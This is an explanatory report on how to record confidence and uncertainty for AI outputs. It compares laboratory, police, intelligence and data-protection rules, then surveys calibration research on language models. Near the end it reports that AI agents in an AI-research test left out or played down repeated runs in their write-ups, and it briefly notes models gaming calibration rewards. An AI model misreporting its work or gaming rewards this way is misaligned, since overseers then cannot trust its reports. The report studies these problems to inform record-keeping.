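Suppose a laboratory measures lead in drinking water and gets 9.6 micrograms per litre, where the legal limit is 10. The laboratory identifies what could have shifted the figure and estimates each effect as a standard deviation: 0.3 for variation between repeat measurements, 0.2 for the reference solution and 0.17 for the volume of the sample. If the effects are independent, it combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.4. It then usually doubles this to get a range with roughly 95% coverage, and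 would report the result as 9.6 ± 0.8 micrograms per litre.

The range runs from 8.8 to 10.4, so the water might be over the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing else is known about the water, the chance of that is about 16%. A report that gave only "9.6, pass" would leave out this uncertainty, just as the ordinary log entry left out the doubt about the housing claim.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires every calibration certificate to include the measurement uncertainty. A test report must include it only when it is relevant to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the result meets a limit. If a result is far below the limit, for example, a small uncertainty would not change the verdict. A drafter of AI rules could similarly require a statement of confidence only where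 it could change what someone does.

If the laboratory declares that the water passes, it must also have a documented decision rule for handling uncertainty. Under one common rule, 9.6 passes because it is below 10. Under a stricter one, the laboratory subtracts the uncertainty from the limit and passes only results below 9.2, so this sample would not pass. The rule shows the reader how much risk of a wrong "pass" the laboratory accepted.

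ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to mark opinions and interpretations in their reports and document the basis for them. A statement that the lead in a sample probably came from old pipes, for example, would need both. The laboratory's technical records must contain enough information to identify what affected the result and its uncertainty, and to let someone repeat the test under similar conditions. A customer can agree to a simplified report, but the laboratory must keep the omitted information readily available. Medical laboratories usually follow a related standard, ISO 15189, under which they evaluate uncertainty and give this information to users on request.

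These are output-level records, but the uncertainty figure often comes from the method as a whole. Once a laboratory has established the uncertainty of its lead test, it doesn't have to recalculate it for every sample, as long as it can show that the main sources of error are under control. This is reasonable for similar water samples, but in the housing system it would mean attaching the same 95% to every claim, including those with old records.

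Accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, visit laboratories, watch staff at work and read a sample of reports. Laboratories must also compare their performance with that of other laboratories where suitable schemes exist. Typically, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which each measure it without knowing the accepted value. If a laboratory reports 9.6 ± 0.8 and the accepted value is 12.0, its measurement or its uncertainty estimate is probably wrong. A housing agency could similarly check its system's calibration against old claims with settled outcomes.

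## Which police, intelligence and data-protection rules already separate fact from judgement?

Lawmakers and intelligence chiefs required people to mark the status of information well before they wrote rules for AI. EU law requires police to keep facts apart from personal assessments, Europol must grade the information it handles, and US intelligence analysts must state how likely their conclusions are. These rules rely mostly on labels and grades because nobody can repeat an informant's tip to estimate its uncertainty, as a laboratory can with a measurement. UK data-protection guidance and a Californian law on police reports apply similar ideas to AI. None of these texts requires a confidence figure for each AI output.

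### Facts and personal assessments in police files

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers the personal data that police, prosecutors and similar authorities use to deal with crime. Member states had to write it into national law by May 2018. Article 7 requires them to ensure that authorities distinguish, "as far as possible", data based on facts from data based on personal assessments.

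An officer might write in a surveillance note that a man's car was outside a house at 21:10, and add that he was probably there to buy drugs. If a clerk copies both statements into a database in the same form, the next officer who searches for the man's name may mistake the suspicion for something a colleague saw.

Article 7 also applies when one authority sends data to another. The sender must check the quality of the data as far as practicable and, as far as possible, include the information the recipient needs to judge how accurate, complete, reliable and up to date the data are. If the data prove to be wrong, the recipient must be told without delay. Unlike the officers who gathered the information and know its weaknesses, the recipient has only the file. An appeals officer who opens claim 48213 six months after the refusal is in much the same position.

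The line between fact and assessment is not always clear. *The Law Enforcement Directive*, a paper on the directive's conceptual problems, lists the distinction between facts and opinions as one of three issues that make the law's practical effect ambiguous. AI adds another difficulty. If a model rates a man as "high risk" for reoffending, the rating is not a fact about him, but the directive's term "personal assessment" suggests an opinion formed by a person. It makes more sense to treat the rating as an assessment, because the rule is meant to stop readers from mistaking a judgement for an established fact. But the same label would then cover an officer's hunch and a score from a well-tested model.

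### Europol's letters and numbers

Europol, the EU's police agency, collects information from national forces and helps them connect cases. Article 29 of its governing regulation (European Union, 2022, consolidated text) sets out a letter code for the source and a number code for the information.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Nobody doubts the source's authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, or the source has always proved reliable |
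| B | The source has proved reliable in most instances |
| C | The source has proved unreliable in most instances |
| X | Nobody can assess the source's reliability |
| 1 | The accuracy of the information is not in doubt |
| 2 | The source knows the information personally, but the official passing it on does not |
| 3 | The source does not know it personally, but other recorded information corroborates it |
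| 4 | The source does not know it personally, and nobody can corroborate it |

The country that supplies the information assigns the codes as far as possible. Statewatch's *EU law enforcement information exchange guidelines* reproduces a form on which an officer chooses the codes from a list, so assigning them need not take long. The form has a separate set of codes for restrictions on use, such as a ban on disclosing the information in court without permission.

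The number codes mostly indicate evidential basis. Codes 2, 3 and 4 depend on how the source came to know something and whether anything else supports it. Information from an informant who misremembers an event she witnessed would still get a 2. No code corresponds to a probability.

Some of the procedure for assigning the codes would suit AI records well. If information arrives without an assessment, Europol must try to make one and agree it with the supplier. If they cannot agree, Europol assigns X and 4, so a reader can see that the item is ungraded. The ordinary log entry for the housing claim has no marker to show that a confidence figure is missing.

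Europol also may not change a country's assessment without that country's agreement. The equivalent AI rule would stop officer 17 from overwriting the system's 0.62. If the officer thought the figure was too high, they would record that opinion in a separate field, and an auditor could compare the two.

The closest parallel to an AI output is Europol's own analysis. Europol must grade this analysis under the same article, in agreement with the countries involved, but the article gives no method for grading a conclusion drawn from several items. If an analyst combines an A1 report with a C4 rumour, the grade of the result is a matter of judgement. The same problem would arise on a larger scale with a system that draws on thirty data fields.

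The regulation's rule on records about algorithms covers only research and innovation projects. Europol must document how it trained, tested and validated the algorithms, in enough detail for others to verify the accuracy of the results. It must also keep logs of the personal data it processed, solely to verify accuracy, for up to two years after a project ends. The results of these projects must not lead to measures against the people in the data. The more demanding record therefore covers development and not daily use, as with the tablet-inspection model under draft Annex 22.

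The codes may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would repeal and replace the current regulation, though Article 29 applies until a replacement takes effect.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

US intelligence agencies have tried for decades to say how sure they are of their judgements. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts how the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976 the agency piloted a system that used percentages for the probability that a judgement was valid and letters for confidence in the sources, but it later dropped it.

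The subject became more urgent after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had technical amendments since. It contains this scale:

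| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must take their terms from one of the two columns. A product that uses terms from both must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing.

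Directive 203 separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability itself, which engineers usually call a confidence score. Confidence is how solid the grounds for the judgement are, including the amount and quality of the source material. An analyst must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood term, because readers of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might not know which phrase gives the odds.

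The directive also covers the basis for a claim and the kind of claim it is. Analysts should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including the age of the information, and clearly separate the underlying intelligence from their assumptions and judgements. If a judgement depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. In the housing case, the assumption was that the claimant still earned what she had two years earlier, and someone who had to write that down might well have asked her for a payslip.

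Each agency must also train its analysts in the standards every year and regularly evaluate their products against them. This gives the directive more practical force than definitions alone would. But the standards apply to written analysis that people have time to polish, and a benefits agency handling thousands of claims a week could not write a paragraph on assumptions for each one.

### Marking inferences under UK data-protection guidance

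The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has applied the distinction between fact and judgement to AI. It tells organisations to mark inferences as guesses and to record where the data came from and which AI system produced the inference. They should add a note if they learn that the data were inaccurate or that the system had a flaw that may have affected the result. A person can also ask to have evidence against a wrong inference added to their record.

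A UK housing agency that followed this advice would store "not eligible" as an inference that version 4.1 drew from an income record. After the appeal, it would add that the record was out of date. The next official or piece of software to read the file would then be less likely to treat the refusal as independent evidence that the woman's income was too high.

Marking inferences also helps the agency comply with data-protection law, which requires organisations to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal data are not incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. A wrong inference need not breach this requirement if the record presents it as an inference. The separate principle of fairness still requires the system to be accurate enough for its purpose.

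The advice covers the kind of claim and much of the evidential basis, but not confidence. An agency could arguably satisfy the part on marking by labelling a database column "predicted". Every output in the column would then have the same label, however doubtful it was.

The advice also carries fairly little legal weight. On its *About this guidance* page, the regulator describes the guidance as its view of best practice and interpretation of the law, and says it is not a statutory code. The wording on inferences dates from March 2023 or earlier, and the regulator has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

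Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to *Automated decision-making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Separately, the ICO (2026) consulted in the spring on draft guidance about automated decisions. In October it asked for evidence on AI agents, partly to inform the code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists logging among the subjects of that request and explains that the regulator takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. If the advice on marking inferences moved into the code, an agency would find it harder to ignore.

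### AI-drafted police reports in California

Some police forces use software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio. California's SB 524, signed on 10 October 2025, regulates these reports. It was the first US state law to make officers disclose that they had used generative AI to draft a report, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* says police agencies had to adopt a policy by 1 January 2026.

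The enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has four main requirements for a report that AI wrote in full or in part:

- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI helped to write it.
- The officer must sign it to verify that he or she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first draft, meaning the initial text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report.
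- For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used.

Suppose a man tells an officer "I never touched him" beside a busy road, and the software drafts "I touched him". The officer misses the mistake and adds that the man seemed drunk. Even if nobody labelled either sentence at the time, a defence lawyer who obtains the first draft, the signed report and the footage months later can work out that the software misheard the denial and that the officer added the remark about drink.

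This method avoids the risk of wrong labels, but the reader has to watch the footage and compare the texts. That is reasonable for a criminal defence but impractical for an auditor with 10,000 reports. The officer's signature doesn't show which facts the software inferred, because it covers all the facts together. Like the EU's list for face-recognition logs, the Californian audit trail identifies the source material without requiring a score.

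The audit trail also has gaps. The law requires agencies to identify the footage but not to keep it as long as the report, so whether the footage still exists when somebody needs it depends on other retention rules. Agencies also don't have to log each edit between the first draft and the final text, so if two officers worked on a report, the record might not show which of them added the remark about drink. Late amendments narrowed the audit-trail requirements (California Legislature, 2025).

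The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and its director argued in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth", even when they contain errors or biases. That is a reason to expect defence lawyers to use the records, but no evaluation of the law's first year seems to have appeared yet.

### The housing claim with a source grade and a likelihood term

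Applying these scales to claim 48213 shows which parts of them work for AI.

If the income record came from the woman's employer, its source would get a B, because employers usually report pay correctly, and its information would get a 2, because the employer knew her pay first-hand and the housing agency did not. B2 is a decent grade and was probably fair in March 2024, but it doesn't show that the record was two years old by the time of the decision. For data that go out of date, the date is more useful than the grade. Europol's codes don't record age, although it is relevant under both the Law Enforcement Directive and Directive 203.

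The system's output is harder to grade because the codes are designed for sources that can know things personally. The system was right in 95% of tests, which suggests a B. Nobody had checked "not eligible" against any other record, and the agency did not have the current payslip that would have settled the question, so the nearest number is a 4. B4 describes the situation fairly well, as an uncorroborated claim from a source that is usually right. But the 95% is an average, and the system does worse with old or contradictory records, so an agency would need to grade it separately for each type of claim.

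Likelihood is simpler, because Directive 203 defines "likely" as a probability between 55% and 80%. At 62%, the woman was "likely" to be ineligible, as she would have been at 56% or 79%. The agency could also write that she was "unlikely" to be eligible, since 38% falls between 20% and 45%, and an officer might find that wording firmer even though the estimate is the same. If the log contained only the word, an auditor could check calibration only across the whole band.

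An analyst following the directive might add, in a separate sentence, that confidence in the estimate was low because the only evidence of income was two years old. This helps if the system did not account for the record's age when it calculated 0.62, but if it had already lowered the estimate for that reason, the officer would count the same doubt twice. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence staff, criticises confidence levels in general on similar grounds, arguing that the factors that matter for the probability matter equally for the confidence. Recording the figure, the date of the evidence and whether the figure takes that date into account would avoid the problem.

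### How consistently people use the scales

In 1951, Sherman Kent's office at the CIA described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Kent, a founder of intelligence analysis at the agency, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

An official scale helps only if readers can see it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published an online experiment in which 924 people interpreted the terms in Directive 203. Without the official percentages, their interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets beside each term, 66% matched. Putting the percentages behind a link or in a pop-up box did not substantially improve the match. A screen for officer 17 should therefore show "likely (62%)" rather than leave the number in a manual. Even with the range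 shown, people misread about a third of the terms, so an agency should not assume that an officer who saw a label understood it.

Confidence levels have caused more trouble, because the directive has never defined "high", "moderate" and "low". The National Intelligence University's paper, which uses information up to April 2019, reports that agencies disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers were confused, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. ODNI had put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences in 2015 to prevent such confusion, but the paper found that it persisted. The paper relies on a review of documents and internal discussions, so it can't show how often these problems occurred.

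The lesson for AI is to avoid labels that have no test for when they apply. If officers had to mark each output as "strong", "moderate" or "weak" with no further instruction, many would probably choose "moderate". But two officers would nearly always agree on whether a label such as "income record less than twelve months old" applies.

People also struggle to grade a source separately from its information. Europol's codes resemble the Admiralty Code, which defence and security bodies have used since the 1940s. It has six grades for the source and six for the information. Analysts are supposed to assign the two grades independently, but research going back to the 1960s suggests that they rarely pair a reliable source with doubtful information, or the reverse. They seem to let their opinion of the source influence their opinion of what it reported.

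Readers also have difficulty with mixed pairs. In 2023, David Mandel and colleagues published two experiments in which just over 50 professional analysts used the grades given to information to estimate how likely it was to be accurate. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. The housing output's B4 is a mixed pair, so its readers may have the same difficulty. Yet separate grades should be most useful when they differ, since a second grade that matches the first adds little.

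A grade might also mean different things to different readers. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to rate the accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness of information with varying Admiralty grades. An old payslip could be trustworthy but of little use, so a label for AI outputs needs to specify which quality it measures.

Software would remove some of the inconsistency because it can apply the same rule to every output. If the rule is "mark as stale when the record is over twelve months old", claim 48213 gets the same mark whoever is on duty. The rule might still be a bad one, and people would still interpret the mark differently.

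Checking the quality of human reasoning is harder to automate. When 15 trained raters scored 64 analytical reports on hypothetical problems, using criteria based on Directive 203, their individual scores were unreliable. Scores averaged across a group were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report. An agency that wanted to know whether its officers' notes gave adequate grounds for refusing claims would therefore need several reviewers for each note, so it could probably afford to check only a sample.

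## Can AI systems produce a confidence figure worth recording?

A system that picks from a short list of answers, such as "eligible" and "not eligible", can produce a useful confidence figure if somebody has compared its earlier figures with the correct answers. Language models will also give a number when asked, but recent tests have usually found the number too high, especially on hard tasks. A number that is too high can still sometimes help staff decide which outputs to check first.

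### Classifier scores

The housing system is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into fixed categories. It calculates a raw score for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For claim 48213, it gave 0.62 for "not eligible" and 0.38 for "eligible". These numbers have the form of probabilities, but the formula does not ensure that they are well calibrated. They measure how strongly patterns in the training data favour one answer over the other. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that many neural networks of the time gave scores well above their accuracy.

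A provider can correct this by recalibrating the scores on held-out data, which are cases with known answers that it did not use for training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists Platt scaling, temperature scaling and histogram binning as methods. With histogram binning, if held-out outputs with scores around 0.62 were right only 50% of the time, the system reports 0.50 for scores in that range. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers and a temperature of 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75.

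Recalibration requires past claims for which the correct answer is known, and a housing agency may lack these. If a claimant doesn't appeal a refusal, the agency may never learn whether the decision was right, and those who do appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. So the agency would need staff to recheck a random sample of claims.

Recalibration also can't add information that the original scores lacked. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review proposed software fixes and estimate each one's chance of working. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the fixes worked. Platt scaling removed almost all of the mismatch. But the original estimates were nearly as high for bad fixes as for good ones, and Platt scaling leaves estimates in the same order. The corrected figures were probably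 mostly close to 35%, which is accurate on average but little help in choosing which fix to inspect.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. An agency that wanted the set to be right for 98% of claims could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 999 past claims that have verified answers and played no part in training.
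2. For each claim, subtract the score of the correct answer from 1. The result is small when the system favoured the correct answer.
3. Sort the results and take the 980th smallest, because 980 is 98% of 1,000 (one more than the number of claims). Say it is 0.80.
4. For each new claim, include every answer whose score is at least 0.20, which is 1 minus 0.80.

A claim with a score of 0.97 for "not eligible" gets a set containing only that answer. Claim 48213 gets a set containing both answers, so officer 17 would see that the system could not rule out either one at the chosen confidence level.

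The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 98%. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, though a poor model will return both answers more often. It depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which roughly means that the new claim comes from the same pool as the past ones, so that their order carries no information. If a recession changes who applies, or the income data stop updating, the guarantee no longer holds.

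The 98% is also an average, so coverage could be 100% for 900 claims with recent records and 80% for 100 claims with old ones. A log that stored the set would therefore also need the coverage level and the dates of the past claims.

### Figures from language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording.

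A language model drafting the housing refusal letter might have to answer "Have her circumstances changed since March 2024?" with no information later than that date. It might assign a probability of 0.70 to "Her circumstances have not changed", 0.20 to "Her situation is the same" and 0.01 to "She has lost her job". The first wording has a high probability because refusal letters often contain it. But the woman had lost her job, so the least likely of the three answers was true. The 0.70 also understates how strongly the model favours the false claim, because the first two wordings mean the same thing and together have a probability of 0.90.

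This problem is smaller in multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included charts of such tests, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, but less well afterwards. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports another difficulty from its own analysis, which arises when models write out their reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very likely whether or not the reasoning was sound.

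The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a percentage. This number is itself generated text, and often a round one. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, as were 61.1% of those from models that reason first. A log should therefore not treat the difference between 0.85 and 0.87 as meaningful. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated figures were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that a measure based on token probabilities was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

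A model's own hedging, such as "I think" or "might", appears to be a weak substitute for a confidence figure. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with public weights on 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and one that left out something essential, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" with no name. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedges did carry a little information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%.

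A system can also ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning, and report the share in the largest group. If eight of ten answers mean "no change" and two mean "she lost her job", agreement is 80%. Disagreement is a good warning that an answer may be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten trials gave either 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so at least five trials agreed on the same wrong answer.

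### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of outputs in the bin and N is the total. The housing system's 1,000 test claims, 950 of them correct, might divide into bins like this.

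| Confidence bin | Claims | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | 150 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 800 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The ECE is low, at 0.032, or about three percentage points. Like average accuracy, though, ECE can hide a small group of bad cases. In the bottom bin, which contains claims like 48213, the system was right only half the time. ECE also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. This one was overconfident in the bottom bin and underconfident in the middle one.

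ECE would also be zero for the system imagined earlier that attached 0.95 to every output, so researchers often report a second measure, AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence figures are no better than chance at separating the two, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. *CALIBER* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC for this reason, together with the Brier score.

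Results from different papers are hard to compare. Some use different bins, and some, such as *TCSAlgBench* (2026), square the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more influence. Errors in the test also affect results. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points, so part of its apparent overconfidence came from those faults.

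### How well calibrated current language models are

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, from science trivia to logic puzzles for law-school applicants. The models gave an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The error varied greatly with difficulty. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For one year, they gave an average of 34%, and the true chance was about 10%. For 20 years, they gave 81%, and the true chance was 92%. Subtracting the average gap of nine points from every figure would therefore make the easy cases worse.

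The quality of confidence figures also varies between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test.

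How closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy can depend even more on the task than on the model, as results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), it answered questions from a folder of financial documents. Its confidence was at least 90% on each of its 123 answers and averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence on the same documents varied more and matched its accuracy much better. Sánchez's grading software marked some correct answers wrong, so the results from the financial documents somewhat overstate the models' overconfidence.

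The third test was much harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 problems in the main analysis averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Some of this gap comes from the selection, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to favor overestimates.

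| Task | System | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | Claude Fable 5 | about 92% | 89% | Sánchez |
| Six question sets | 11 models | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| Financial documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 83% | Sánchez |
| Reviewing software fixes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Reviewing software fixes | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
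| Unsolved mathematics | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| Reviewing software fixes | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |

A housing agency therefore can't rely on a vendor's general claim that its model is well calibrated. It needs a test on housing claims.

The mathematics result also shows that badly inflated estimates can still be useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. Someone with the time and money for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those with the highest estimates, without treating the estimates as literal probabilities. The AUROC was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. For the agents that reviewed software fixes, it was between 0.51 and 0.58, so their figures were poor even for ranking.

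### Why models guess, and whether training can help

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that common tests encourage language models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune models to do well on such tests may therefore be rewarding bluffing. Nature published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

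"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" earns zero. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than 0.9.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated figures, because a model could guess and still report 10% confidence. Right-or-wrong scoring neither rewards nor punishes that report. Michael and colleagues mention that people who rate answers during training may prefer the ones that sound sure, which could also inflate the figures.

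Developers can directly reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a training method that gives one point for a right answer, then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% loses 0.24 points on average and stating 100% loses 0.40, so the model does best by stating 60%. Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models do game badly designed rewards, with accuracy suffering most on harder questions.

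Training can improve the calibration of an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to estimate at each step whether it would eventually complete its task. In a text-based household simulation, the training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate. This is encouraging, but a simulated household is very different from a benefits office, and the training required thousands of attempts with known results.

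Changing the instructions is easier. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a fix was correct, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The change only lowered all of GPT's estimates by a similar amount. Claude's estimates fell more for bad fixes than for good ones, though with 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

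A model's internals may also hold better information about its accuracy than what it writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal calculations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the stated figure to match the signal reduced calibration error, but this requires access to the model's internals.

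### Unfamiliar cases, long documents and multi-step work

A classifier has to divide its scores among the answers it knows, even when none fits. An out-of-domain case, such as the self-employed claimant mentioned earlier, might still get a score of 0.97. Recalibration doesn't solve this, because the held-out cases it uses usually come from the same source as the training data. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods on increasingly distorted data and found that calibration got worse for all of them. A separate check for unusual inputs, such as the out-of-domain trigger in the ISO draft on logging, would help more here than the score.

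Long texts raise a different problem, because one figure has to cover many claims. If a refusal letter contains 20 statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 54%. An appeals officer couldn't tell from either number which statement to check. Sánchez describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables of results with three invented statements about how a study worked, all in the same tone. This single incident doesn't show how often such mixtures occur, but it does show why any single figure for the whole reply would have been misleading. The system would need to split the text into claims and score each one, which costs more and requires a test of whether the separate scores are reliable.

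Agents that carry out long tasks have given the least reliable confidence figures so far. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through their tasks gave an average confidence of 77%, while about 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the last step the average had fallen to 65%, which was still much too high. A fall in confidence during a task isn't necessarily a sign of failure either. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's estimates dropped during 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed.

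An agent's final report can also mislead without giving a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, and Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method devised by people. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

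Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance, and their transcripts show that both had recognised this. Fable 5 described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also played down how much their methods drew on existing work.

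Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, which is a problem for anyone designing a confidence field. A high confidence figure for "this run scored higher than the baseline" could have been correct. The write-ups misled readers by leaving out the reruns, which the researchers found in the record of what the agents had done.

### What deployers can get from commercial models

Many organisations use language models by sending questions to a vendor's computers and getting answers back, which limits the figures they can log.

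| Figure | Availability to a deployer |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Some models only |
| Stated confidence | Nearly always, by asking for it |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Usually, but ten answers cost about ten times as much |
| Recalibrated figure | Yes, if the deployer has enough outputs with verified outcomes |
| Conformal prediction set | Yes, with verified outcomes and a score for each possible answer |
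| Signals from inside the model | Only if the deployer can run the model itself |

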